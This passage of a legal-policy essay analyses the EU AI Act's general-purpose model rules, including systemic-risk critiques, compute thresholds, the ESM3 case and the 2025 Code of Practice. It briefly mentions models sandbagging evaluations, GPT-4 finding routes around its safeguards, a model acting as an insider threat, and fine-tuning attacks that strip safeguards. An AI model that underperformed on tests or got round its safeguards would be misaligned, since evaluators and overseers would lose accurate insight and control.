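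An employer might use a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants instead of going through the toolmaker. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. This exception is a remnant of Article 4c in the Council's 2022 text, but it is much narrower. It removes only the original provider's duty to help the new one and does not affect its duties under Articles 53 and 55.

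Supervision is also split between member states and the Commission, which Marcelin (2026) calls a "hybrid enforcement model" in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. A national authority checks the CV tool, while the AI Office supervises the model inside it. If the authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply any information the Office considers relevant within 30 days.

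If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office can supervise both. The 2024 wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems. The 2026 amendments, shown in the European Commission's *Article 75*, made it their only supervisor, except in areas such as regulated products, critical infrastructure and the police. For example, national toy inspectors would still supervise a talking teddy bear, even if the company that makes it had trained its own model.

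These links mostly pass on information, which doesn't always fix the fault. Suppose the toolmaker finds that its tool marks down women's CVs and that no change to its instructions cures this. If the model is below the upper tier, Chapter V does not require the developer to correct it. Developers of upper-tier models must reduce systemic risks, and recital 110 mentions discrimination. But the risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and bias may not be, since even a program as simple as COMPAS was accused of it. Either way, the toolmaker is responsible for the finished tool, and the only company able to repair the model may have no clear duty to do so.

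## 2024–2026: whether "systemic risk" is a sound legal category

The developer of an upper-tier model has to correct a bias in it only if the bias counts as a systemic risk, and the Act gives no clear test for that. Legal scholars were criticising the systemic-risk category before the final text was public. Some object to the definition, some to the compute threshold, and some to having a separate regime for models at all. The Commission can change the threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects, but changing the definition requires a new law.

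### Whether the definitions are circular

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, and systemic risks by reference to high-impact capabilities. Kutterer calls these definitions "tautologically structured". From them, a developer can learn only that the risks to look for are those of advanced models. Carey calls the definition of high-impact capabilities "recursive" and adds that it always compares a model with models that already exist. The standard can therefore change while a developer is still training a model.

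Kutterer tested the definition on GPT-4, using the "system card" OpenAI published in March 2023, which described risks such as disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and the spread of weapons. She found that smaller predecessors already posed most of these risks. The one newly observed risk came from connecting GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find dangerous alternatives to things its safeguards blocked. If "specific to" means "found only in", this would have been GPT-4's only observed systemic risk, and disinformation would not have counted, although recital 110 names it. A newer model would produce a different list, but the wording would cause the same problem.

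A more sensible reading is that the extra danger from a stronger model is specific to that model, even when the type of risk is old. For example, a weak model might give an attacker a little help with a cyberattack, while a much stronger one makes a previously impractical attack practical. Recital 110 fits this reading because it states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

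"Tautological" is also slightly too strong. "The ten tallest buildings in Europe" is a relative description, but anyone who can measure buildings can find them. The Act's problem is that it lacks a method of measurement. Carey points out that Annex XIII lists criteria for designating a model without specifying how to weigh them or whether the Commission must consider them all. Kutterer expected this vagueness to encourage developers to contest their classification.

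Carey's broader complaint is that the Act makes scientific uncertainty about AI a permanent part of the law. He borrows an example from fisheries. EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets aimed to let small fish escape, but scientists later questioned whether it was wise to keep removing the large ones, which were the most likely to breed more large fish. The example partly undercuts his complaint, because the net rules failed by fixing one scientific view in law, and a fixed list of AI dangers could fail in the same way. A relative definition at least changes with the technology. Citing the regulation scholar Julia Black, Carey acknowledges that detailed rules adapt badly to surprises, while vague ones leave companies unsure what is required.

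### Two meanings of "systemic"

Carey argues that the AI Act uses "systemic" to cover much more than the spreading failures that worry banking supervisors. Most of the harms the Act addresses, such as damage to elections or deeper inequality, arise from interactions between a model and society. Financial regulators could also study the 2008 crisis, whereas in August 2025 Carey still described the systemic risks of AI as speculative and diffuse.

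Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, give an idea of how wide the category can become. They adopt the Act's definition, take it to mean large-scale risks to society, and acknowledge that finance uses the term differently. They arrive at 13 categories of risk:

- loss of control over AI, security, and warfare
- democracy, fundamental rights, discrimination, and information
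- the economy, and concentration of power
- the environment, and harms to non-humans, including AI that might be able to suffer
- failures of governance, and irreversible change to society

They also list 50 sources of these risks, from biased training data to races between developers.

To make the taxonomy, the team searched three academic databases for work that combined AI with phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" or "societal impact". The search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which left 112 documents to check in full. Of these, 86 met the criteria. The team then noted which risks and sources of risk each document discussed. They call this a "rapid review" and planned a more thorough one. Many of the documents had not gone through peer review, and the team did not judge whether any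 of the risks was plausible.

The taxonomy is therefore a survey of what academics write about, and its search terms made a broad result likely. It covers AI in general, not only general-purpose models. Several of its categories are hard to reconcile with the Act's conditions. A failure of governance, for instance, is difficult to describe as a risk specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for stricter rules on models. None of this makes the list wrong, but the list is poor evidence that the legal category has 13 parts. It is better evidence for Carey's point that people use one name for very different harms.

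The Act keeps some of the financial meaning. Its definition requires that a risk can spread at scale across the value chain, and recital 110 mentions a single event that sets off a "chain reaction" affecting a whole city. Uuk and colleagues list "algorithmic monoculture" among their sources of systemic risk, where many organisations depend on the same few models and suffer when those models fail. If a fault in one model appears in hundreds of products on the same day, the comparison with banks is quite close. It fits much less well when a terrorist uses a chatbot to plan an attack, because that harm does not depend on a chain of failures.

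Lawmakers can give an existing term a new meaning, and renaming systemic risks "large-scale risks" would not change anyone's duties. Borrowing the term from finance does more harm if it leads people to expect the measurements that banking supervisors have, such as the loans and debts on a bank's books. No comparable figure exists for a model's effect on democracy.

Kutterer found a possible method for judging whether a risk is systemic in platform law. A study of Russian disinformation that the Commission published in 2023 weighed how dangerous content was against how many people saw it, so more dangerous content needed a smaller audience to pose a systemic risk. By that logic, helping a single user with a biological weapon could be a systemic risk, while a mild bias would have to reach millions. Kutterer cautions against simply applying the method to models, partly because the public cannot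 see a model's output as it can see posts on a platform.

### Proportion, and systems that escape both regimes

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the duties for upper-tier models do not fit genuine risk-based regulation. He says such regulation weighs risks against benefits, rests on evidence, and matches the regulatory burden to the danger of a particular use, which a general-purpose model does not have. He also thinks systemic risks cannot be quantified, because they concern effects on the EU market or society rather than the probability of a specific harm. Carey adds that the Act sorts AI systems into several levels of risk but divides models only by whether they have systemic risk, which leaves little room for proportionality.

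Ebers's legal point is weak because the Act defines systemic risk as a kind of "risk", and its definition of risk includes probability. His practical point is better, since nobody can reliably quantify that probability for most of the harms in recital 110. Carey describes the classification accurately, but the duties less so. Developers of models in the upper tier have to reduce the risks they find, so a model that turns out to be fairly harmless should need less work than a dangerous one.

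Kutterer had already answered that a new category of risk widens the risk-based approach without abandoning it. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, defends the category differently, arguing that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A developer controls the architecture, the training data and the built-in safeguards. Drawing on the law professor Philipp Hacker, he argues that more depends on those choices as the model becomes more capable and widely used. This justifies giving developers heavier duties as their models improve, but it doesn't establish how capable a model must be before those duties begin.

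The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, supported Ebers's research. His paper is still awkward for companies that want to return to the product-safety framing, because he criticises the high-risk rules just as strongly. He argues that legislators chose the high-risk uses with little evidence, and that the list can cover harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicates in a dataset, unless the provider shows that an exception applies. If arbitrary categories were a reason to delete the model rules, they would also be a reason to delete much of the rest of the Act. Ebers concludes instead that guidelines, codes and standards can repair both sets of rules.

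Carey's more original objection is that some risks can escape both regimes. Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot on an upper-tier model. Because companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses, the company has to do little more than tell users they are talking to a machine and mark the output as artificial. Yet the public uses the model through the chatbot, which with millions of users could cause the harm that put the model in the upper tier. Carey worries that companies will deliberately put powerful models into products that count as low-risk.

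The gap is narrower than he suggests, because the model's developer must assess systemic risks from the model's use, including in a chatbot. But that developer may know little about the product. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) identify related gaps in the rules on serious incidents. An upper-tier developer must report an incident to the authorities, but the Act does not specifically require it to warn other companies that have built on the same model. A developer below the upper tier has no duty to report, even if someone has died. If the product is not high-risk either, only its provider has to report, and only if it has reason to believe that its system presents a risk.

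Carey does not claim to have an easy solution. Giving systemic-risk duties to every company that builds on a powerful model would burden small companies most and divide the work of managing a single risk among many companies.

### Neutrality between technologies

Meyers and colleagues judge the Act by technological neutrality, a principle that EU lawmakers have long accepted. The principle can mean treating technologies that do the same job alike, writing laws that survive technical change, or leaving the market to decide which inventions succeed. The Act's definition of an AI system does well by these standards because it describes what a system does, however its maker built it. The compute thresholds do badly because the providers of two equally capable models may have different duties if one model took more computation to train.

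They cite EU telecoms law as a warning. The EU's 2002 definition of a communications service covered traditional phone calls but not many internet calling services. Companies offering much the same service therefore competed under different rules, and complained about it for years until a later law removed the distinction.

The paper is fairly moderate, though Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in these rules, were among those that gave it support or input. It accepts that a legislator may use a technical measure that is a reasonable proxy for risk, and notes that industry wanted specific, measurable thresholds. A perfectly neutral test would depend only on what models can do. The Act already contains that test in its definition of high-impact capabilities, which Kutterer and Carey find empty. Making the law more neutral would therefore worsen the problem they describe, unless the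 Commission also adopted good tests of capability.

Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as another simple threshold. It is neutral, easy to measure and hard to manipulate, and it reflects how many people a model could affect. However, nobody knows the number until after release, as Google pointed out in 2023, and some of the worst misuse needs only one user. User numbers are more useful as a supplement, and Annex XIII already includes them.

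### What training compute misses

Meyers and colleagues summarise the case for a compute threshold from a 2024 paper by Heim and Koessler. It starts from the link between compute and performance. More capable models can do more damage if misused or if they pursue the wrong goals, and people are likely to use them more widely and rely on them more heavily. Developers can measure compute objectively and early, and outsiders can verify it. On this view, the threshold only has to identify models for closer examination.

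Kutterer predicted in January 2024 that any compute threshold would "decay over time", because smaller models trained on more and better data were already beating larger ones. But a model with half the parameters trained on twice as much text needs just as much compute, so the smaller models are evidence against the threshold only if they also took less compute to train.

By November 2025, according to Meyers and colleagues, developers were using several methods that save computation. They were choosing their data more carefully, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve reasoning, combining small specialised models, and using distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student". Meyers and colleagues report that distillation is considered central to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models performed very well at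 relatively low cost.

The effect on the threshold can be large. The earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens came to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the line. Suppose another company has this model write 5 trillion tokens of text and trains a student with 10 billion parameters on them. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes the usual six:

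2 × (100 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) + 6 × (10 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is about an eighth of the threshold, even including the computation used to generate the training data. The student will not match its teacher at everything, but Meyers and colleagues report that smaller models can come close, especially on narrow tasks. They think a student is also likely to inherit the teacher's risks. Under the Commission's guidelines, a student counts as part of the original model if the teacher's developer made it or had it made, but not if a rival made it. The duties that apply to two equally dangerous students can therefore differ depending on who trained them.

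Carey raises the further problem that developers can improve a model's answers by letting it do more computation when it responds, without adding to the training total that the Act counts.

The threshold can also cover too many models. Carey cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the leaders exceed any fixed threshold tenfold within about a year and a half of crossing it, and models well behind them cross it too. He puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 at around 25. A rule meant for the most advanced models can thus include ordinary ones and miss an efficient one near the frontier. These examples show that both errors can happen, but not how often.

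Defenders of the compute threshold can reply that the Commission may designate an efficient model below it and exempt a harmless one above it. Exemption is meant to be exceptional, and Meyers and colleagues infer from this that legislators worried more about missing a dangerous model than about burdening a safe one. The defence that compute only triggers scrutiny is weaker for the Act than for thresholds in general, because the Act's extra duties begin as soon as a model crosses the threshold.

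Ebers also objects that the threshold was political, writing that France and Germany successfully lobbied to keep Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it. The late cut from 10^26 to 10^25 counts against this, because it brought both companies closer to the upper tier. A political origin would not by itself make 10^25 a bad threshold, since any exact figure would have been partly arbitrary.

Meyers and colleagues expect the threshold to matter less over time. EU merger law still relies on thresholds because there are so many mergers, but few companies make the most capable models, so the AI Office can get to know each of them. This is reasonable for well-known developers. To notice a new company with an efficient model, however, the AI Office would still need either a numerical threshold or a test that developers can run themselves.

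### ESM3, a protein model outside both regimes

The biology model ESM3 has become a test case for several of these criticisms. A user gives it partial information about a protein, such as part of its amino acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or keywords for its function, and ESM3 predicts the rest. This could speed up the design of vaccines and treatments, but it could also help someone design a pathogen. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3's developer should have the upper tier's duties, and conclude that the developer currently seems to have none of them.

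They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. These ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not experiments. Researchers they cite doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. The case for putting ESM3 in the upper tier therefore rests on a possible danger that nobody has measured.

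The model's training compute would not have drawn attention to it. The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which anyone can download, but that figure probably belongs to a larger version. The smallest has 1.4 billion parameters, and with the 771 billion training tokens the paper reports, the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Both figures are below the upper tier's threshold. The lower one is also below the guidelines' marker of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model, although the paper says even the smallest version exceeds that marker.

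A more basic question is whether ESM3 is general-purpose, which a model must be before it can have systemic risk in the legal sense. The guidelines' marker covers only models that generate language, images or video, and the guidelines give models of weather or physical systems as examples that fall outside. The Act itself is less clear. ESM3 passes recital 98's marker of a billion parameters, and Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input or output to consider when designating a model. Qureshi and colleagues reasonably infer that legislators had biology in mind. Still, designing many kinds of protein may not amount to the "wide range of distinct tasks" that the definition requires.

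Protein design is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and someone planning an attack would ignore ESM3's intended purpose anyway. This weakens a possible product-safety argument that ESM3 is a specialised tool and that the law should regulate its uses. Only the developer can take precautions such as restricting access. It already does this for the two larger versions, which it offers online with safety filters, but restricting the small version would come too late because people have already downloaded it.

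### What each criticism would change

| Criticism | What would change | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The definitions are circular | The definition, by dropping "specific to"; or the benchmarks, by naming tests of capability | Parliament and Council for the definition; the Commission for benchmarks |
| "Systemic" covers unlike harms | The definition, by separating failures that spread through shared models from other large harms | Parliament and Council |
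| The upper tier is not proportionate | The way the rules apply, through guidelines, codes and standards | The Commission, developers and standards bodies |
| Risky systems escape close oversight | The regime, by adding duties for widely used systems built on upper-tier models | Parliament and Council |
| Compute is a poor and non-neutral proxy | The threshold, by giving more weight to capabilities and users | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
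| Specialised models such as ESM3 escape | The guidelines, by dropping the language criterion; or the regime, by allowing designation of models that are not general-purpose | The Commission for the guidelines; Parliament and Council for the regime |

Moving the compute threshold would do little about efficient models. A threshold low enough to cover the distilled student in the example would also cover many ordinary models, and a higher one would miss even more of the efficient ones. The Commission would do better to publish capability tests and keep compute as an early warning. This would also resolve most of the complaint about circularity, because "the most advanced models" would then mean those that score best on the published tests.

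Qureshi and colleagues prefer that the Commission designate ESM3 under the existing law and revise its guidelines to match. They also discuss amending the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to enter the upper tier. This would close the gap completely but remove one of the few firm limits on the Commission's power to designate. Export controls on biological models, or rules in the EU's planned Biotech Act, would be narrower, but export controls would not address misuse inside the EU.

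Neither Carey nor Ebers calls for leaving general-purpose AI unregulated. Carey's criticism of the gap between models and systems would be the hardest to address within the Act's present structure. Closing the gap would mean putting new duties on the companies that build products, many of them small, and one of the main reasons for regulating model developers was to reduce the burden on those companies.

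## 2025: the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. For a toy, a harmonised standard would do so. No such standard existed for general-purpose models in 2025, so a voluntary Code of Practice took its place. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. On 18 July it issued guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover.

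### Why there was no standard

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes how manufacturers in established industries judge whether a product is safe enough. They list its hazards, rate each one for severity and likelihood, and use the ratings to place each hazard in a grid of nine or 25 boxes. The box shows whether the risk is tolerable or needs more work. Detailed technical rules can leave very little to opinion. For medical tests that diagnose conditions like HIV, the Commission has specified how many experiments to run, whether lay people or experts should carry them out, and what score a test must reach.

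This method needs an intended use, which a general-purpose model lacks. People therefore tend to discuss generic dangers, such as hate speech or leaks of personal data, which are hard to turn into a test with a pass mark.

Most machine-learning models are also harder to assess than conventional software, which engineers can check part by part because people designed each part. Engineers have to judge these models by testing them from outside. Pouget and Zuhdi report that an international standard on software safety recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems. The Commission's research centre assessed eight promising AI standards and found all of them middling or poor in maturity and detail. A new standard usually takes about three years to write.

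Their article dates from March 2024, but the gap remained when the Code was nearly finished. In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reported on an expert meeting about "risk tiers", levels of danger developers can use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The experts hoped to lay the foundation for a common standard and concluded that a complete one would need further work.

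The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore describe the Code as a temporary tool. If standards bodies take too long or produce inadequate standards, the Commission can write technical specifications itself, as it did for the HIV tests.

### How experts wrote the Code

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, academics, civil society groups and member states, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists three earlier drafts, from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025.

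The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every developer of a general-purpose model, and the transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model. The Safety and Security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

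### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

| Step in the Code | What the developer does | Counterpart in product law |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Writes a policy for managing systemic risks across its models | The quality management system of a maker of high-risk AI systems |
| Identification | Lists the systemic risks that a model could pose | A toy maker's list of hazards |
| Analysis | Tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm | Tests from a harmonised standard, such as a tug on a teddy bear's eyes |
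| Acceptance | Compares the results with limits in its own framework | The pass mark in the standard |
| Mitigation | Adds safeguards and assesses the model again | A safer design, protective parts and warnings |
| Model Report | Sends the AI Office its results and its reasons for going ahead | The technical file, which a toy maker keeps and shows on request |
| Incident reporting | Reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines | A toy maker's duty to tell the authorities at once about a dangerous toy |

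The model in the earlier example, with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, is just above the threshold for the Act's upper tier. To address the risk of cyberattacks, its developer must define measurable tiers of capability in its framework and describe the safeguards each tier requires. The first tier might be a model that helps a beginner carry out known attacks, and the second a model that can break into well-defended systems by itself. The developer must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

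To find out which tier the model has reached, the developer works out attack scenarios, collects outside information such as records of past incidents, and tests the model. Its estimate of the risk can be a range of probabilities and costs, or a word such as "moderate". The appendices, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, require testers to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a likely attacker could. Testers must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it can. The appendices suggest allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

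Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable, or the model is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed. The second exception reduces the work on minor models, much as one certificate can cover many identical toys.

If the tests put the model in the first tier, the developer can filter its training data, train it to refuse certain requests, block suspicious users or open it only to vetted customers. These safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them.

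The chapter is most precise about model theft. Developers must protect a model at least against a group equivalent to about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also protect it against insiders, which by the chapter's definition can include the model itself. The listed measures include multi-factor login, encryption of a stated strength and access checks at least every six months. An inspector could easily verify most of these, because computer security is old enough to have agreed practices. The chapter can only call for "at least state-of-the-art" methods to address loss of control over a model.

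"State of the art" means something different in the Code than in product law. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the Commission understood the term in the AI Act to mean well-established techniques, not the latest experimental research. The Code's glossary defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. This definition is stricter, but it makes it harder to tell whether a developer has done enough.

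The Model Report is due by the time of release. It must contain all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each evaluation, so that the AI Office can check the developer's interpretation against what the model did. It must also explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The developer must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model hasn't changed. The developer publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

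After release, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

In its guidelines, the Commission also states that the AI Office will treat the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident. In practice, this closes the gap in the Act's definition of that term unless a court disagrees.

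### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Under the Code, the developer defines the risk tiers, interprets the tests and chooses what safety margin to add. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The AI Office can question that judgement but doesn't approve the model before release. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore follow the Code faithfully, yet set different limits and reach opposite decisions.

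Product law also relies heavily on self-assessment. A toy maker can check its own teddy bear, and manufacturers in many industries apply their own policy on acceptable risk, but usually within limits that someone else has set. Toy law requires a maker to go to an outside examiner if no harmonised standards exist, which was the situation AI developers were in in 2025. For general-purpose models, the absence of standards instead left the decision with the company. The Code's outside evaluators only partly make up for this, because they report what they find but cannot refuse a certificate.

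This arrangement has a good practical defence. An outside examiner in 2025 would also have had no agreed standard for passing a model, and the Commission's guidelines acknowledge that external evaluators are still developing their methods and may use inconsistent ones. Requiring a certificate would have moved the guesswork from the developer to the examiner, though the examiner would have had the advantage of not selling the model.

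Much therefore depends on whether the AI Office can challenge what developers send it. In a statement published with the final chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. The chairs had worked closely with the Office for nine months and praised its staff, so their criticism deserves some weight. I give less weight to their claim that the chapter is the best framework of its kind in the world, since they led the drafting.

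Common limits could still emerge from practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape what people around the world expect of leading developers. If the AI Office compares the frameworks it receives and presses the most lenient companies to justify their limits, the companies' limits may converge. Standards bodies could then turn them into formal standards.

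### Four mandatory risks, and the place of fundamental rights

Every developer that follows the Safety and Security chapter must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident, or makes the result much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
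- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For other risks, the developer starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a long list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and sexual images made without consent. It then decides which of these are systemic risks of its model.

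Critics objected that this demoted fundamental rights. The first draft of the Code had placed large-scale discrimination in the same group as cyberattacks and loss of control. Under the final text, a developer can consider discrimination, conclude that it isn't a systemic risk and take no further action. Yet the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights alongside public health and security, without ranking them lower.

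The chairs' statement contains the legal argument for this choice, though it doesn't discuss the choice directly. The chairs write that the Act's definition centers on risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Ordinary bias is hard to fit under that definition because much simpler programs can show it too. The final text still covers rights in part. Its definition of harmful manipulation mentions damage to fundamental rights, and developers must explain in the Model Report how they went through all five types of risk, so their supervisor would see if they ignored discrimination.

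The legal argument justifies leaving out ordinary bias, but not every risk to rights. A very capable model might, for example, work out a person's health or sexuality from scattered posts that a weaker model couldn't connect. The Code itself lists capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a possible source of systemic risk.

Adding discrimination to the mandatory risks would have caused a different problem. The Code requires measurable tiers based on capability for each of the four mandatory risks but allows other criteria for the rest, so a developer would have had to define how much discrimination a model may be capable of before the risk becomes unacceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi report that European standards bodies were reluctant to set such limits for fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority. Consumer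 and digital-rights groups agreed that these decisions belong in the democratic process. The same objection applies more strongly to a private company. However, it supports having elected legislators or the Commission set the limits, and the Code leaves developers of biased models without any.

### Who signed, and who did not

The Code's official page, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Fewer of them took on the systemic-risk steps, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with upper-tier models. Many signatories took on little more than the duties to document their models and respect copyright.

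The main attraction of signing the Code is easier supervision. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and says it may take this into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

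Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the rules would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far. It must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. xAI seems to have found the systemic-risk rules easier to accept than those on describing its models and training data.

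Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act on at least one measure, because it usually requires both internal and outside testers, while a recital of the Act lets developers choose between them. But a voluntary code can ask for more than the legal minimum. Meta has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs, though a company that objects to one of the Code's measures can meet the law in another way.

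DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, were not on the list either. Their absence alone doesn't show that they refused, since they may never have applied.

### When a model counts as general-purpose

These duties apply only to general-purpose models. As an "indicative criterion", the guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission thought it impossible to list every task a general-purpose model must be able to do, and chose compute because even a small company can usually estimate it.

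The figure of 10^23 is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its consultation. It changed the figure after deciding that some of its sample models, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. The final guidelines describe eight models of about that size. One has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens:

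6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) = 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

This is above the threshold, but a model in the same list with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it because it was trained on far less text. A model can therefore exceed recital 98's marker of a billion parameters without meeting the criterion.

Language matters because a model that can use it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission believes that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. But the criterion is not decisive. A model that only transcribes speech or only writes songs is not general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP. A model below the threshold can also qualify, in exceptional cases, if it can do many different things.

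The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The compute threshold is less exact than it looks, because companies do their own measuring and the guidelines only require an estimate to be accurate within 30%. For the example model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, an honest estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 would be within that margin and would put the model below the upper tier.

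### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Many companies train existing models further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a model provider if it significantly changes the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The threshold for this, a third of the original training compute, is also only indicative.

Suppose the CV toolmaker adapts the example model by training it on a billion tokens of job advertisements and CVs. If the training adjusts all 100 billion parameters, it takes

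6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

The threshold is a third of the original's 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4 × 10^24, which is more than 6,000 times what the toolmaker used. The toolmaker therefore doesn't become a model provider, though it is still the provider of a high-risk system. To exceed the threshold, it would need to train on about 6.7 trillion tokens, a third of the original's training text. It would then have to notify the Commission and take on the upper tier's duties, because under the guidelines, a model built on an upper-tier model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too.

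The European Commission expects that companies that modify models will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

The rule works less well if the original developer keeps its figures secret. A company that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For an upper-tier model this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the true figure in the example. For any other general-purpose model it is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The version of the example model trained on 10 trillion tokens would normally have a limit of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If its developer doesn't disclose enough for an estimate, the limit for its customers drops to a sixtieth of that, enough compute to train on about 56 billion tokens.

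*Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the consultation paper with the final text, points out that the one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. If the original developer trains its model further, the result still counts as the same model, however much compute the training uses, but the developer has to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date.

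To justify the one-third rule, the Commission cites the Blue Guide, its manual on product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes that aim to alter its original performance, purpose or type. The general test in the guidelines is similar, but the one-third criterion measures how much work went into a change, while under product law, what matters is the change's effect on the product. Even a cheap change can therefore be decisive under product law. For example, a shop that re-covers a teddy bear in flammable fabric becomes its manufacturer even if the fabric costs 50 cents.

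This criterion is sensible for most companies, because it lets them adapt a model without needing legal advice on whether they have made a new one. It fails for dangerous changes that take little compute. The Code mentions "fine-tuning attacks", in which someone trains a model further to remove its safeguards. These can take a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the criterion would not make the attacker a provider. The AI Office could still apply the general test and argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, but someone who removes safeguards on purpose is unlikely to send the Office a Model Report.

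The original developer therefore has to prepare for small modifications, and the guidelines partly assume this. They shift responsibility to the company making a large modification on the grounds that the original developer couldn't have foreseen its effect on systemic risk. That reasoning is much weaker for a well-known modification that costs a few hundred euros. The Code requires safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. For some models, the most effective safeguard may be not publishing the parameters.

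## 2025–2026: models that cause harm before they are released

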